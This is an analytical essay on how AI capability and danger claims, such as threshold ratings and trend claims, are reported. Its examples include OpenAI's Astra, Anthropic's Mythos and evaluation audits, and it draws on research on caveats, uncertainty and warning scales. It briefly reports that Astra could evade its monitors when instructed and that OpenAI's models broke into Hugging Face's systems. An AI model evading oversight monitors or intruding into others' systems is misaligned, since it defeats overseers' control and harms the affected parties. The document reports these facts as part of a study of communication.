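6. A company's first becomes the world's first. The web address of Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, contains the words "becomes first model to cross critical cybersecurity threshold", though the displayed headline doesn't. Readers could infer that no rival had a model this dangerous. OpenAI had called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level". As the Michael Dukakis Institute put it, Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". Anthropic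 doesn't rate its models on that scale, so Astra's rating can't show whether Mythos Preview would have reached the same level in April.

Journalists merge the two claims, and so do AI companies and nonprofits. OpenAI ended its 18 August post about safeguards and a possible threshold crossing by saying that "the capabilities of frontier models are rapidly accelerating", a claim about the trend that the post gave no measurements to support. The introduction to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's regular assessment of AI companies, moves straight from "a turning point in capabilities of advanced AI systems" to thresholds that those systems have crossed.

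A writer can put both claims in one sentence without confusing them. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said the model is "a significant step up in cyber capabilities and meets our Critical threshold". Both claims are about cybersecurity, but each has its own evidence. The comparison with Sol supports the first, and the attacks on real software support the second.

### Astra in the news

OpenAI's notice of 7 August contained a threshold verdict, "cannot rule out", and a looser remark about "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), published the same day, described OpenAI's action in its headline and quoted "cannot rule out" in its first sentence. A Reuters story, published in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat as *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*, kept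 the uncertainty with the word "Possible", though it replaced capability with risk. Reporters could therefore fit the story into a headline without presenting the finding as confirmed.

The headline of Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* (2026) changed both parts of OpenAI's notice. It replaced "significant advancements" with "Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs", and the verdict with "Could Reach 'Critical' Capability Threshold". The cautious-sounding "could reach" suggests that Astra might reach the threshold with further development, whereas OpenAI meant that it might already have the ability.

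In a post on 18 August, OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may meet" the critical cybersecurity threshold. Forlini (2026) went further in Fortune that day. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra "presented a 'Critical' cybersecurity risk", and later referred to "the fact that Astra met the critical cybersecurity threshold".

The mistake, if it was one, is easy to understand, because elsewhere in the post OpenAI wrote that "we have determined that Astra models may have a critical level" of cyber capability. Without the "may", that is roughly Fortune's sentence. Forlini also reported on a press briefing by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so the firmer wording may have come from there. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. That doesn't make Fortune's earlier sentence accurate, because a reader deciding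 in August how urgently to act would have thought the evidence was stronger than OpenAI had described in writing.

The formal rating on 1 September gave journalists a confirmed finding to report. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) again focused on the company's decision and also reported OpenAI's admission that the limits would stop some legitimate security work. A headline about access shows readers what will change for them without implying anything about general progress.

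Two days later, a much bigger claim took over the headlines. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed a press briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a system has reached AGI is a separate question from whether AI progress is steady or whether the system has new dangerous capabilities. A model could reach AGI exactly on trend, and the definition doesn't mention harm. Unlike a score on Epoch's index, AGI also has no agreed test.

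News outlets disagreed about who made this claim. Axios attributed it to the company in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote for VentureBeat that OpenAI said the model likely marked the onset of AGI. But Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported for Android Authority that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI and that Brockman had given a personal view. The difference matters because a company's official position has usually been checked more than its president's closing remark.

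Horne also kept the other claims apart. The summary at the top of the article had separate points for Astra's improved abilities, its status as "OpenAI's first model" to reach the company's Critical level, and AGI. Axios was equally careful in its text, which called Astra "the first model OpenAI has designated" as Critical. But someone who saw only the headlines that week would have read that Astra was dangerous and then that it was AGI, and could easily have assumed that it was dangerous because it was AGI. OpenAI's rating came from hacking tests and would stand even if Astra fell far short of AGI.

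According to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026), which summarised the Axios story, Brockman also called Astra a "generational leap". That is defensible as a comparison with Sol, but less so with the trend. Readers can't tell from the phrase which comparison he meant.

### Mythos in the news

On the day of the Mythos announcement, Axios ran the headline "Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks", which gives a decision and the reason for it but no claim about the overall pace of AI.

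In a much more sweeping essay published about a week later, Goldstein called Mythos "the most advanced AI model in history". Even if that was true, it is unremarkable because the frontier keeps rising. On Epoch's index, a new model has taken the top spot about every two months since September 2024.

The essay also reported that, according to Anthropic, Mythos was "literally too powerful to release". Anthropic's actual position was that release depended on safeguards it didn't yet have. The phrase makes a judgement about a model and its current safeguards sound like a permanent property of the model. Readers who remembered it that way would have struggled to understand why Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June.

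The essay's central threshold is poorly defined. Goldstein first recounts that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, observed at the end of 2025 that AI had breached a new threshold by discovering a large number of zero-days. In the last lines, Goldstein writes that Bengio has warned of an approaching threshold, which "we have now crossed". Nobody had defined how many zero-days were a large number, so Goldstein could report AI crossing the same threshold twice in a few months. The essay also includes a more precise assessment that fits the later evidence well. Sarosh Nagar, a technical projects lead in the office of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, thought the significant advance was combining several exploits with less human help.

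In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the Substack writer foxphilip makes the opposite complaint, that mainstream newspapers treated Mythos as cybersecurity news and missed its importance for general progress. The essay doesn't count articles, so it can't establish how widespread this was. If it was common, the coverage avoided merging the two claims by omitting the one about general progress. That would be fine for a hospital deciding how fast to update its software, but a government planning for the next few years of AI would need both claims.

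### Audits of evaluation reports

Headline writers depend on company reports, which have often not shown how the test results support the conclusions. The most direct criticism is AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in June 2025. It reviews reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, mainly on biology and cybersecurity, and finds that the companies mostly didn't explain how their results led to their conclusions or what results would have changed those conclusions.

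OpenAI, for example, reported that its model o3 was close to the High threshold in biology but hadn't reached it. On OpenAI's four tests, o3 nearly saturated one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. Those results could be compatible with OpenAI's conclusion, because a written test doesn't measure whether a novice can do laboratory work, but OpenAI didn't make that argument. Google DeepMind gave scores from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison.

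Anthropic sometimes compared one model with another, which gives evidence of a trend, where readers needed to know whether a model had crossed a threshold. It pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, a model that might be dangerous, but the weaker model could still be above the threshold. On simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already succeeded on two of the three networks.

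AI Lab Watch also collected cases in which a different test set-up produced a very different score.

| Test | Score in the weaker set-up | Score in the stronger set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |
| Google DeepMind's one test of AI research | 0.15 (one attempt) | 0.72 (several attempts) |
| One set of Meta's cyber tests | 5% (Meta) | 100% (other researchers) |

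The first row also matters for trend claims. In Anthropic's tests, the next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24, only 0.03 more than Sonnet 3.6. The gap between Anthropic's set-up and METR's was ten times as large as that gain. Anyone who compared one company's old score with another group's new one could therefore have reported a large improvement that came entirely from the difference in set-ups. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.

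Stein-Perlman chose these cases because they were striking and acknowledges that they aren't a systematic sample. A conclusion can also be right even when the explanation for it is missing. AI Lab Watch accepts that Meta's model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, even though Meta's tests were too weak to show it.

The companies' conclusions soon changed. The follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reports that within a few months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology. If a model might be dangerous, public safety depends on its safeguards, so readers need evidence about both the model and whether the safeguards work.

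*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) was a more systematic check of three reports from that spring, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used STREAM, a checklist of what a report should disclose about each chemical or biological test. Two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, all three settled disagreements, and the companies could then object. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least in part, but no report met the other seven. None specified concrete results that would have overturned its conclusion, the same gap AI Lab Watch had found.

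One of their examples shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. Both scored 59%, so readers of OpenAI's report would have seen no improvement. The test's creators recommend a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

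The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison covered more companies but addressed a simpler question. For one model from each of eight companies, it recorded which tests the developer had described in four areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, automated AI research, and deception or other misaligned behaviour), how the developer had run them, and which threshold they informed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described tests in all four areas, xAI in three and Meta in two, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba hadn't described any. In total, the developers had described tests for 17 of the 32 combinations of company and area.

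Companies that tested their models didn't always say whether the results crossed a threshold. xAI published Grok 4's scores in biology and cybersecurity without linking them to any level in a safety framework. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold in cybersecurity but remained below the critical level, a result that a headline could misreport as crossing the critical level. The comparison shows what each company disclosed, but a company can describe its tests at length and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

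The main successor is the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June, three months before Astra's release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the highest risk assessment grade, a C+. The report found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. Thresholds were still rarely quantitative. Because the graders relied mainly on public information, a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as poor testing.

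Readers can't easily judge evaluators' independence from the evaluation reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. METR is a partial exception. It discloses at the start of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

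These later audits don't fully replace Stein-Perlman's, because they mostly grade how a company tests and what it discloses, not whether a particular verdict follows from the scores. Stein-Perlman's site for such checks was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI has since answered part of the criticism by publishing indicative thresholds for Astra's main biology tests.

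### "On trend, therefore safe"

METR's 2025 reports on OpenAI's models show how a trend claim can be used carefully as evidence of safety. After evaluating GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous by automating AI research or by letting a model copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR then checked whether the new model was incremental. It estimated an on-trend time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) and found no changes to the model's design, training incentives or access to tools that would greatly affect the risk.

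This argument works because it starts from a safety margin. If the last model was well below the dangerous level and the new one is an ordinary step up, the new one is probably below it too. The trend tells us how fast the margin is shrinking, but it can't tell us how big the margin was. For a measure that grows by doubling, the remaining time is:

time left = log₂(dangerous horizon ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

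Suppose, purely for illustration, that the danger starts at a horizon of 40 hours and that horizons double every four months.

| Current horizon | Doublings left | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 42 minutes (METR's estimate) | 3.9 | 16 months |
| 5 hours 50 minutes (the top of METR's range) | 2.8 | 11 months |
| 30 hours (invented) | 0.4 | 7 weeks |

All three models could be exactly on trend, but only for the first two would "on trend" be reassuring about the next release.

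The margin can also shrink faster than expected. Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon had doubled more than twice, when the usual pace would have produced less than one doubling. Much of the difference could be measurement error, since the top of METR's range for the earlier model almost meets the bottom of its initial range for Opus 4.6. A cautious planner would still have treated the margin as much smaller. Such an argument therefore needs an expiry date, and someone has to repeat it with new measurements before then.

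The measure must also track the danger in question. A time horizon for software work is closely related to automated AI research, less closely to hacking, and hardly at all to laboratory biology. METR limited its conclusion to two threat models for which the measure made sense. Applying the same conclusion to cybersecurity would have been a mistake, because hacking skill can rise faster than general ability.

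By August 2026, the argument no longer applied to hacking because OpenAI had already rated Sol High, one level below Critical. Even an ordinary gain in general ability could come with a move to Critical. As foxphilip wrote of Mythos, if such an advance is on trend, "this just shows how steep the trendline is".

### Are danger warnings marketing?

A company that warns about its own product is also telling customers and investors how powerful that product is. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Anthropic published its claims about Mythos without releasing the model because it wanted to build excitement about something that wasn't ready, especially with a stock-market listing ahead. The essay also objects to commentators who repeat revenue forecasts that it likens to marketing for investors.

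The best version of this case doesn't require anyone to lie. A company can choose its most alarming results and describe them in the most dramatic terms, and if it withholds the model, few people can check. Mythos was also expensive to run, so if Anthropic couldn't have served it to everyone at a profit, restricting it to wealthy partners might have been the sensible commercial choice anyway.

The case against treating these warnings as publicity is that they have been costly and that outsiders have confirmed important parts of them. foxphilip argues that a company that has spent over a billion dollars training a model and faces fierce competition is unlikely to give up sales just for publicity. The essay adds that AISI and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had voiced concern, and that neither is known for hype. Powell's concern is evidence that serious people believed the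 warning, but AISI's tests are much better evidence that it was right.

OpenAI also gave up time and computing power for its precautions with Astra. According to OpenAI, it paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company also published unflattering results, such as how easily Astra could evade its monitors when told to. A company interested only in marketing would probably have left those out. However, OpenAI took these steps partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so they are only partly evidence that it believed its warning about Astra.

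Both sides have a point, because a statement can be true and also be good advertising. The motive affects how much weight an unsupported warning deserves. For example, if one in five of a company's models is dangerous, and the company warns about all of those and half of the harmless ones, a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 33%. An independent test can change that figure much more, whatever the company's motive. The marketing theory of Mythos fits the evidence poorly, because the partners and AISI had a working model in April, and it could carry out attacks that no earlier model had completed in AISI's tests. The theory is more plausible for the looser claims, such as the "leap" in finding flaws, which nobody has measured properly.

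Companies also have commercial reasons to offer reassurance, so a reader who discounts only warnings will underestimate the risks. Most of the verdicts that Stein-Perlman criticised were claims that models were not dangerous. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described a related problem, "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than rivals' when they differ little on the largest risks.

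The dispute is older than any of these models. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It at first released only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

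GPT-2 is a poor guide to Astra or Mythos, although sceptics can fairly cite it as a case where the warning was much too strong for the model. In 2019, OpenAI had no published threshold for a model to cross, and its main evidence was that the text looked convincing. In 2026, both companies could point to working attacks on real software, and outside testers had tried the models themselves. OpenAI was also uncertain about the GPT-2 decision, and presented the staged release partly as an experiment in responsible publication. People who remember it as "OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous to release" are treating a precaution as a finding, which is the fifth error on the list.

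## What research on science communication shows

Many people confuse a precaution with a finding when they recall GPT-2. Researchers have studied similar mistakes in health news, climate reports, official statistics and disaster warnings. Some ran experiments, which can show that a change in wording altered what readers thought. Much of the best-known evidence on exaggeration is weaker because it comes from comparing existing texts, which can show only that two things tend to occur together.

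### Where exaggeration starts

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked whether the exaggeration people often blame on journalists was already in the press releases. They compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

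| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it if the press release did | News stories that had it if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims of cause based on a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures imply that 70% to 90% of the exaggerated news stories followed a press release with the same kind of exaggeration. In the rest, journalists added the exaggeration.

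The study was correlational, so it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. A press officer and a journalist might independently overstate an exciting paper in the same way. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, which makes a causal link likely. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) largely replicated the pattern with press releases from 2014 and 2015.

The study doesn't settle whether exaggeration attracts more coverage. In all three categories, exaggerated press releases were about seven percentage points more likely to lead to a news story. Each difference could easily be due to chance, but the confidence intervals also allow for a gain of more than 20 points.

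Some evidence suggests that journalists tend to tone scientific claims down. The University of Michigan's *Journalists tend to temper, not exaggerate, scientific claims, U-M study shows* describes research that used a computer model to estimate the level of certainty expressed in scientific papers and in the news. This result is compatible with that of Sumner and colleagues, because journalists could tone down the average claim while still repeating the particular overstatements that Sumner and colleagues looked for.

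The main lesson for AI is that the first public wording matters a great deal. But the comparison is imperfect, because a university press release is based on a peer-reviewed paper, while an AI company usually writes both the technical report and the announcement. The report that a checker would use as the baseline could therefore already be exaggerated.

### Whether better press releases improve the news

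Five years later, some of the same researchers ran a trial with nine British press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). The offices sent them draft press releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of these to four groups. For one group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" for a correlation. For another, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant change of synonym. The press offices could reject any suggestion.

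The researchers then analysed 2,257 news stories in two ways. The first analysis compared the groups as randomised, whether or not the press offices had accepted the suggestions. The second ignored the groups and compared press releases by their final content, so it is correlational.

| Result in the news | Randomised comparison | Comparison by final content |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% with suggestions, 52% without | 60% if the press release matched, 32% if not |
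| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| Story included a statement about cause and effect | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

Only the headline result was statistically significant in the randomised comparison, and even that is fragile. Across the 144 press releases in the two relevant groups, the researchers suggested changes to 22 headlines, and the press offices adopted nine. Nine changes could hardly raise the share of all news headlines that matched the evidence by four points. The improvement also appeared only in the group that got both kinds of suggestion. In the group that got only wording suggestions, 49% of news headlines matched the evidence, slightly less than in the control group.

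The trial had little chance of finding a large effect because most press releases were already careful. About 82% of main claims matched the evidence without suggestions, compared with 91% when press offices received them. The press offices may have improved their habits before the trial or because of it.

The test of cause-and-effect statements was stronger, since 40% of press releases made one with the suggestions, compared with 17% without them. If a fifth of news stories repeat such a statement, that 23-point gap should produce a gap of about five points in the news. The researchers found a gap of about that size, but its confidence interval also includes no effect.

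The press releases with suggestions got about as much coverage as the others. In the correlational comparison, those with a cause-and-effect statement got more (66% against 52%), perhaps because press officers added caveats when they expected a lot of interest. The effect on coverage matters more for a small evaluator competing for attention than for a leading AI company, whose new model will be in the news whatever the press release says.

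### What a caveat does to readers

Only 14% of British health press releases from 2011 that needed a caveat about cause and effect had one, according to a finding cited in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019). The researchers suspected that writers leave caveats out because they expect readers to find them confusing or dull, and they ran experiments to check.

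In one study, 164 people read nine short science stories. Three had no caveat, three had a general one about the need for more research, and three also gave a specific reason for caution. One group rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered this rating by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. The other group rated how interesting the stories were, and the caveats changed that by less than half a point. In a follow-up with 99 new participants, caveats made almost no difference to how easy people found the stories to understand.

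The researchers randomised the caveats, which provides good evidence that caveats made the stories seem more cautious without making them less interesting. In a further experiment, journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which press releases to publish, and caveats did not affect how newsworthy the students found the releases.

Even caveats that made no sense lowered perceived confidence by about six points. For example, one "caveat" to a study of testosterone and empathy was that testosterone also increased activity in part of the brain, which doesn't limit the conclusion. The same material had no such effect when it followed an introduction such as "In an exciting development". So readers partly respond to the signal that a caveat is coming, whether or not they understand the caveat.

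Bott and colleagues see this as a reason to include caveats even when they are hard to follow. But if an article says that a model is well ahead of past progress and then adds that its developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability, the reader may become less sure of everything in the article. The experiments measured confidence in the researchers overall, not whether readers knew which statement the caveat applied to.

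The participants also had to click through each story to the end, where the caveat always appeared. Ordinary readers may never get that far, and journalists have repeatedly pointed out that people are unlikely to read a whole article. In *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, interviews suggest that press officers care whether a caveat is present but not necessarily where it is.

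Whether news stories keep the caveats in press releases is less certain. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, combined 996 press releases with 1,250 news stories and found that the odds of a caveat in the news were more than nine times as high if the press release had one. This study was also correlational.

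### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives ordinary words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how people understood these words, using 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages.

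Most readers took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University. An event with a 70% chance of happening is three times as likely not to happen as one with a 90% chance (30% versus 10%).

The researchers also showed some participants, chosen at random, the number next to the word, as in "very likely (more than 90 per cent)". Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of people understood the panel's meaning from words alone and 40% with the numbers added. Because the assignment was random, the numbers probably caused the improvement. The benefit was especially large for the most extreme words. Even with the number in the sentence, most people's answers didn't match it.

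Budescu (2016) suggested that the IPCC pair probability words with numbers and let authors narrow the standard range when the evidence allowed. For example, if "likely" normally meant 60% to 85%, authors could write "likely (65%–75%)".

This advice suits a forecast about AI, such as the chance that the next model will set a record, but it doesn't directly fit a verdict like "cannot rule out", which gives no probability. Readers may still infer one, and one reader could take the phrase to mean "almost certainly not" while another takes it to mean "probably". Budescu's experiments suggest that such disagreement is likely, but they didn't test this phrase.

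### Numerical ranges and trust

Many communicators worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range, and others saw the figure with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower. The added sentence reduced trust in the number from 4.5 to 3.5 on the researchers' scale, while the range made no significant difference.

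The table combines the four online experiments. It gives effects in standard deviations, so –0.5 means the average reader's trust fell by half the usual spread between people.

| Effect compared with a single figure | Numerical range | Explicit statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

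The numerical range gave more information than the verbal statement, so the comparison isn't purely between numbers and words. Readers who see "between 1.41 and 1.56 million" know that the unemployment estimate isn't wildly wrong, while readers who see "somewhat higher or lower" have to guess how far off it could be. The verbal statement may have reduced trust more because it was vague.

The format also mattered. In the third experiment, a range without a central figure and a figure with a plus-or-minus sign both significantly lowered trust, but a figure followed by its range did not. Adding the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either.

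The researchers changed one figure in a real article about unemployment on the BBC website. Readers who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted the number and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found something similar with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but didn't affect trust in the source.

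Older research was less reassuring. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes American studies in which giving a range made the government seem honest and competent to 25% to 49% of participants, but dishonest or incompetent to 8% to 20%. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when people react in opposite ways.

In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, but this hardly changed how uncertain readers thought the number was. Without context, people didn't know whether a range was wide or narrow. This is a particular problem for AI scores. METR's initial interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was extremely wide, from 6 to 98 hours, but a reader might treat it like any other range.

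These findings probably apply better to trend claims, which are about measured numbers, than to threshold claims. They may also depend on who is speaking. The BBC readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them 5.3 out of 7 on average. A company that reports the uncertainty in its own product's score has a commercial interest in the result, and readers might see a wide range as honesty or as an excuse.

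### One number for two dimensions

Warning scales have the same problem as AI headlines when a single level seems to be the answer to two questions. In three well-known cases, the organisations responsible changed the scale or its wording.

The Saffir-Simpson scale rates hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5. It originally gave each category a wind speed and a typical storm surge, the rise in sea level caused by a storm. But surge also depends on the storm's size and the shape of the coast. Hurricane Ike hit Texas in 2008 as a Category 2 storm and produced a surge of about 20 feet, though the scale listed 6 to 8. Hurricane Charley hit Florida in 2004 as a Category 4 and produced only about 7 feet, though the scale listed 13 to 18. Someone who relied on the category to decide whether to evacuate could have made the wrong choice in both storms.

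In 2010 the US National Hurricane Center removed storm surge from the scale and added "wind" to the scale's name. Separate surge warnings became a regular service in 2017. These changes separated the two claims, so a forecaster could give a storm a low wind category and still issue a surge warning. The separation mattered for safety because surge had caused about half of the deaths directly due to Atlantic tropical storms and hurricanes in the United States between 1963 and 2012, and wind less than a tenth, as calculated by Edward Rappaport of the Hurricane Center.

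In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) used six pandemic phases to track how far a new flu virus had spread. Phase 6, the highest, required sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions, but the illness didn't have to be severe. When the WHO declared Phase 6 for swine flu on 11 June, it called the pandemic moderate in severity. Many people still took the highest phase to mean the greatest danger, and critics later accused the WHO of exaggerating.

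An independent review in 2011 found the phases needlessly complex and criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity. In 2013 the WHO replaced the numbered phases with four named ones. It later published a separate method for assessing severity, based on how easily the virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how much it strains health services.

The Torino scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999, rates the danger from an asteroid from 0 to 10. It combines the chance of a collision with the damage one would do, so a lower rating can describe a much larger disaster. Level 8 is a certain collision that would cause local destruction, while level 6 is a serious but uncertain threat of a global catastrophe.

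In December 2004 the asteroid Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino scale, the highest rating any object has had, when its chance of hitting Earth in 2029 briefly rose to 2.7%. More observations soon ruled out that collision. Astronomers reworded the scale in 2005 after concern that it was causing needless alarm. Levels 2 to 4 changed from "events meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". They also revised level 1 to say there was no cause for public concern. The rewording clarified how people should respond, but the scale still combined probability and damage in one number.

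| Scale | What the level measured | What readers could miss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saffir-Simpson | Mainly wind | Storm surge | Removed surge from the scale and added separate warnings |
| WHO pandemic phases | Spread | Severity | Replaced the numbers and added a method for severity |
| Torino | Probability and damage combined | Which of the two was high | Reworded the levels and kept one number |

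None of the three organisations seems to have published a before-and-after test of whether the public understood the new version better. The hurricane forecasters came closest. Before the separate surge warnings started, Betty Morrow and colleagues surveyed forecasters, emergency managers and coastal residents and found strong support for them, though this doesn't show that people would understand the warnings correctly.

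The cases are therefore good evidence that a single level can mislead, but much weaker evidence about which solution works. OpenAI's Critical rating is most like a hurricane category, because it measures one kind of danger and readers may take it as a judgment of the whole model. But wind speed has a physical unit and anyone with instruments can check it, whereas a company's experts decide whether an AI model meets a threshold.

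### Threshold language

Climate scientists are still arguing about the term "tipping point", which the IPCC uses for a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025) that the term combines several properties that don't always occur together. For example, the loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-reinforcing, but it isn't abrupt on a human timescale. They would rather name each property separately.

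They also argue that the term implies a precision that scientists don't have. One review put the threshold for the collapse of a major Atlantic current anywhere between 1.4 °C and 8 °C of warming. In some climate models, the current collapses in one run and continues in another with identical emissions, so an exact threshold may not exist.

People also confuse policy targets with tipping points, a mistake that is especially relevant to AI. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a target for limiting warming, but Kopp and colleagues found that news stories and scientific papers often called it a tipping point. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that even people at the international climate negotiations commonly mixed the two up. If readers expect catastrophe at exactly 1.5 °C and then see nothing dramatic, scientists could lose credibility.

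AI companies' thresholds are also policy choices, and a model can cross one without any visible change in the world. Some thresholds may coincide with a real change in what a model can do, such as completing an attack for the first time, but a threshold alone doesn't show that such a change happens there.

Tim Lenton, a climate scientist who helped establish the term "tipping point", told Grist that the paper criticizing it misrepresented efforts to clarify the concept and could give readers the false impression that tipping points don't exist. In his experience, the term helps people understand climate risks. This is a fair objection to dropping a word just because people sometimes misuse it, since a system may have a real threshold even if nobody knows where it is.

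There is little direct evidence about how information on tipping points affects readers. Kopp and colleagues cite one experiment that randomly assigned people to receive information about gradual climate change, tipping points or neither. The two kinds of information didn't produce significantly different beliefs about whether people could control climate change. This gives little support to the fear that hearing about tipping points makes people feel helpless, or to the hope that it makes them act. Kopp and colleagues present their own claims about lost credibility and fatalism as hypotheses to test.

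### Repeated warnings

If several AI models in a row get a danger warning and nothing terrible happens, people might ignore later warnings. The evidence on whether this happens with other kinds of warnings is mixed.

Some of the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado warnings in the United States. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. This was a correlation, though they adjusted for other differences among tornadoes and among places.

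In a 2015 survey, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, which fits the earlier result. But people's own estimates of the false-alarm rate didn't match the real rate and didn't predict what they did. This is puzzling because if people had consciously lost faith in the warnings, their estimates should have predicted their behavior.

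By contrast, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that a false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated for the next hurricane. They studied residents of the Carolinas after two storms in 1996, the first of which had led to evacuations that turned out to be unnecessary in some places. Residents used several sources to make their own judgements, and the mistaken order was only one of them.

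In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affect people's responses to warnings. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, using advice that gave more or fewer false alarms. Many false alarms reduced trust and made people less likely to follow the advice, but modest reductions in the false-alarm rate made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost improved their decisions. This suggests that a false alarm damages trust less if the warning stated the probability, though the road-salting task was hypothetical and the stakes were low.

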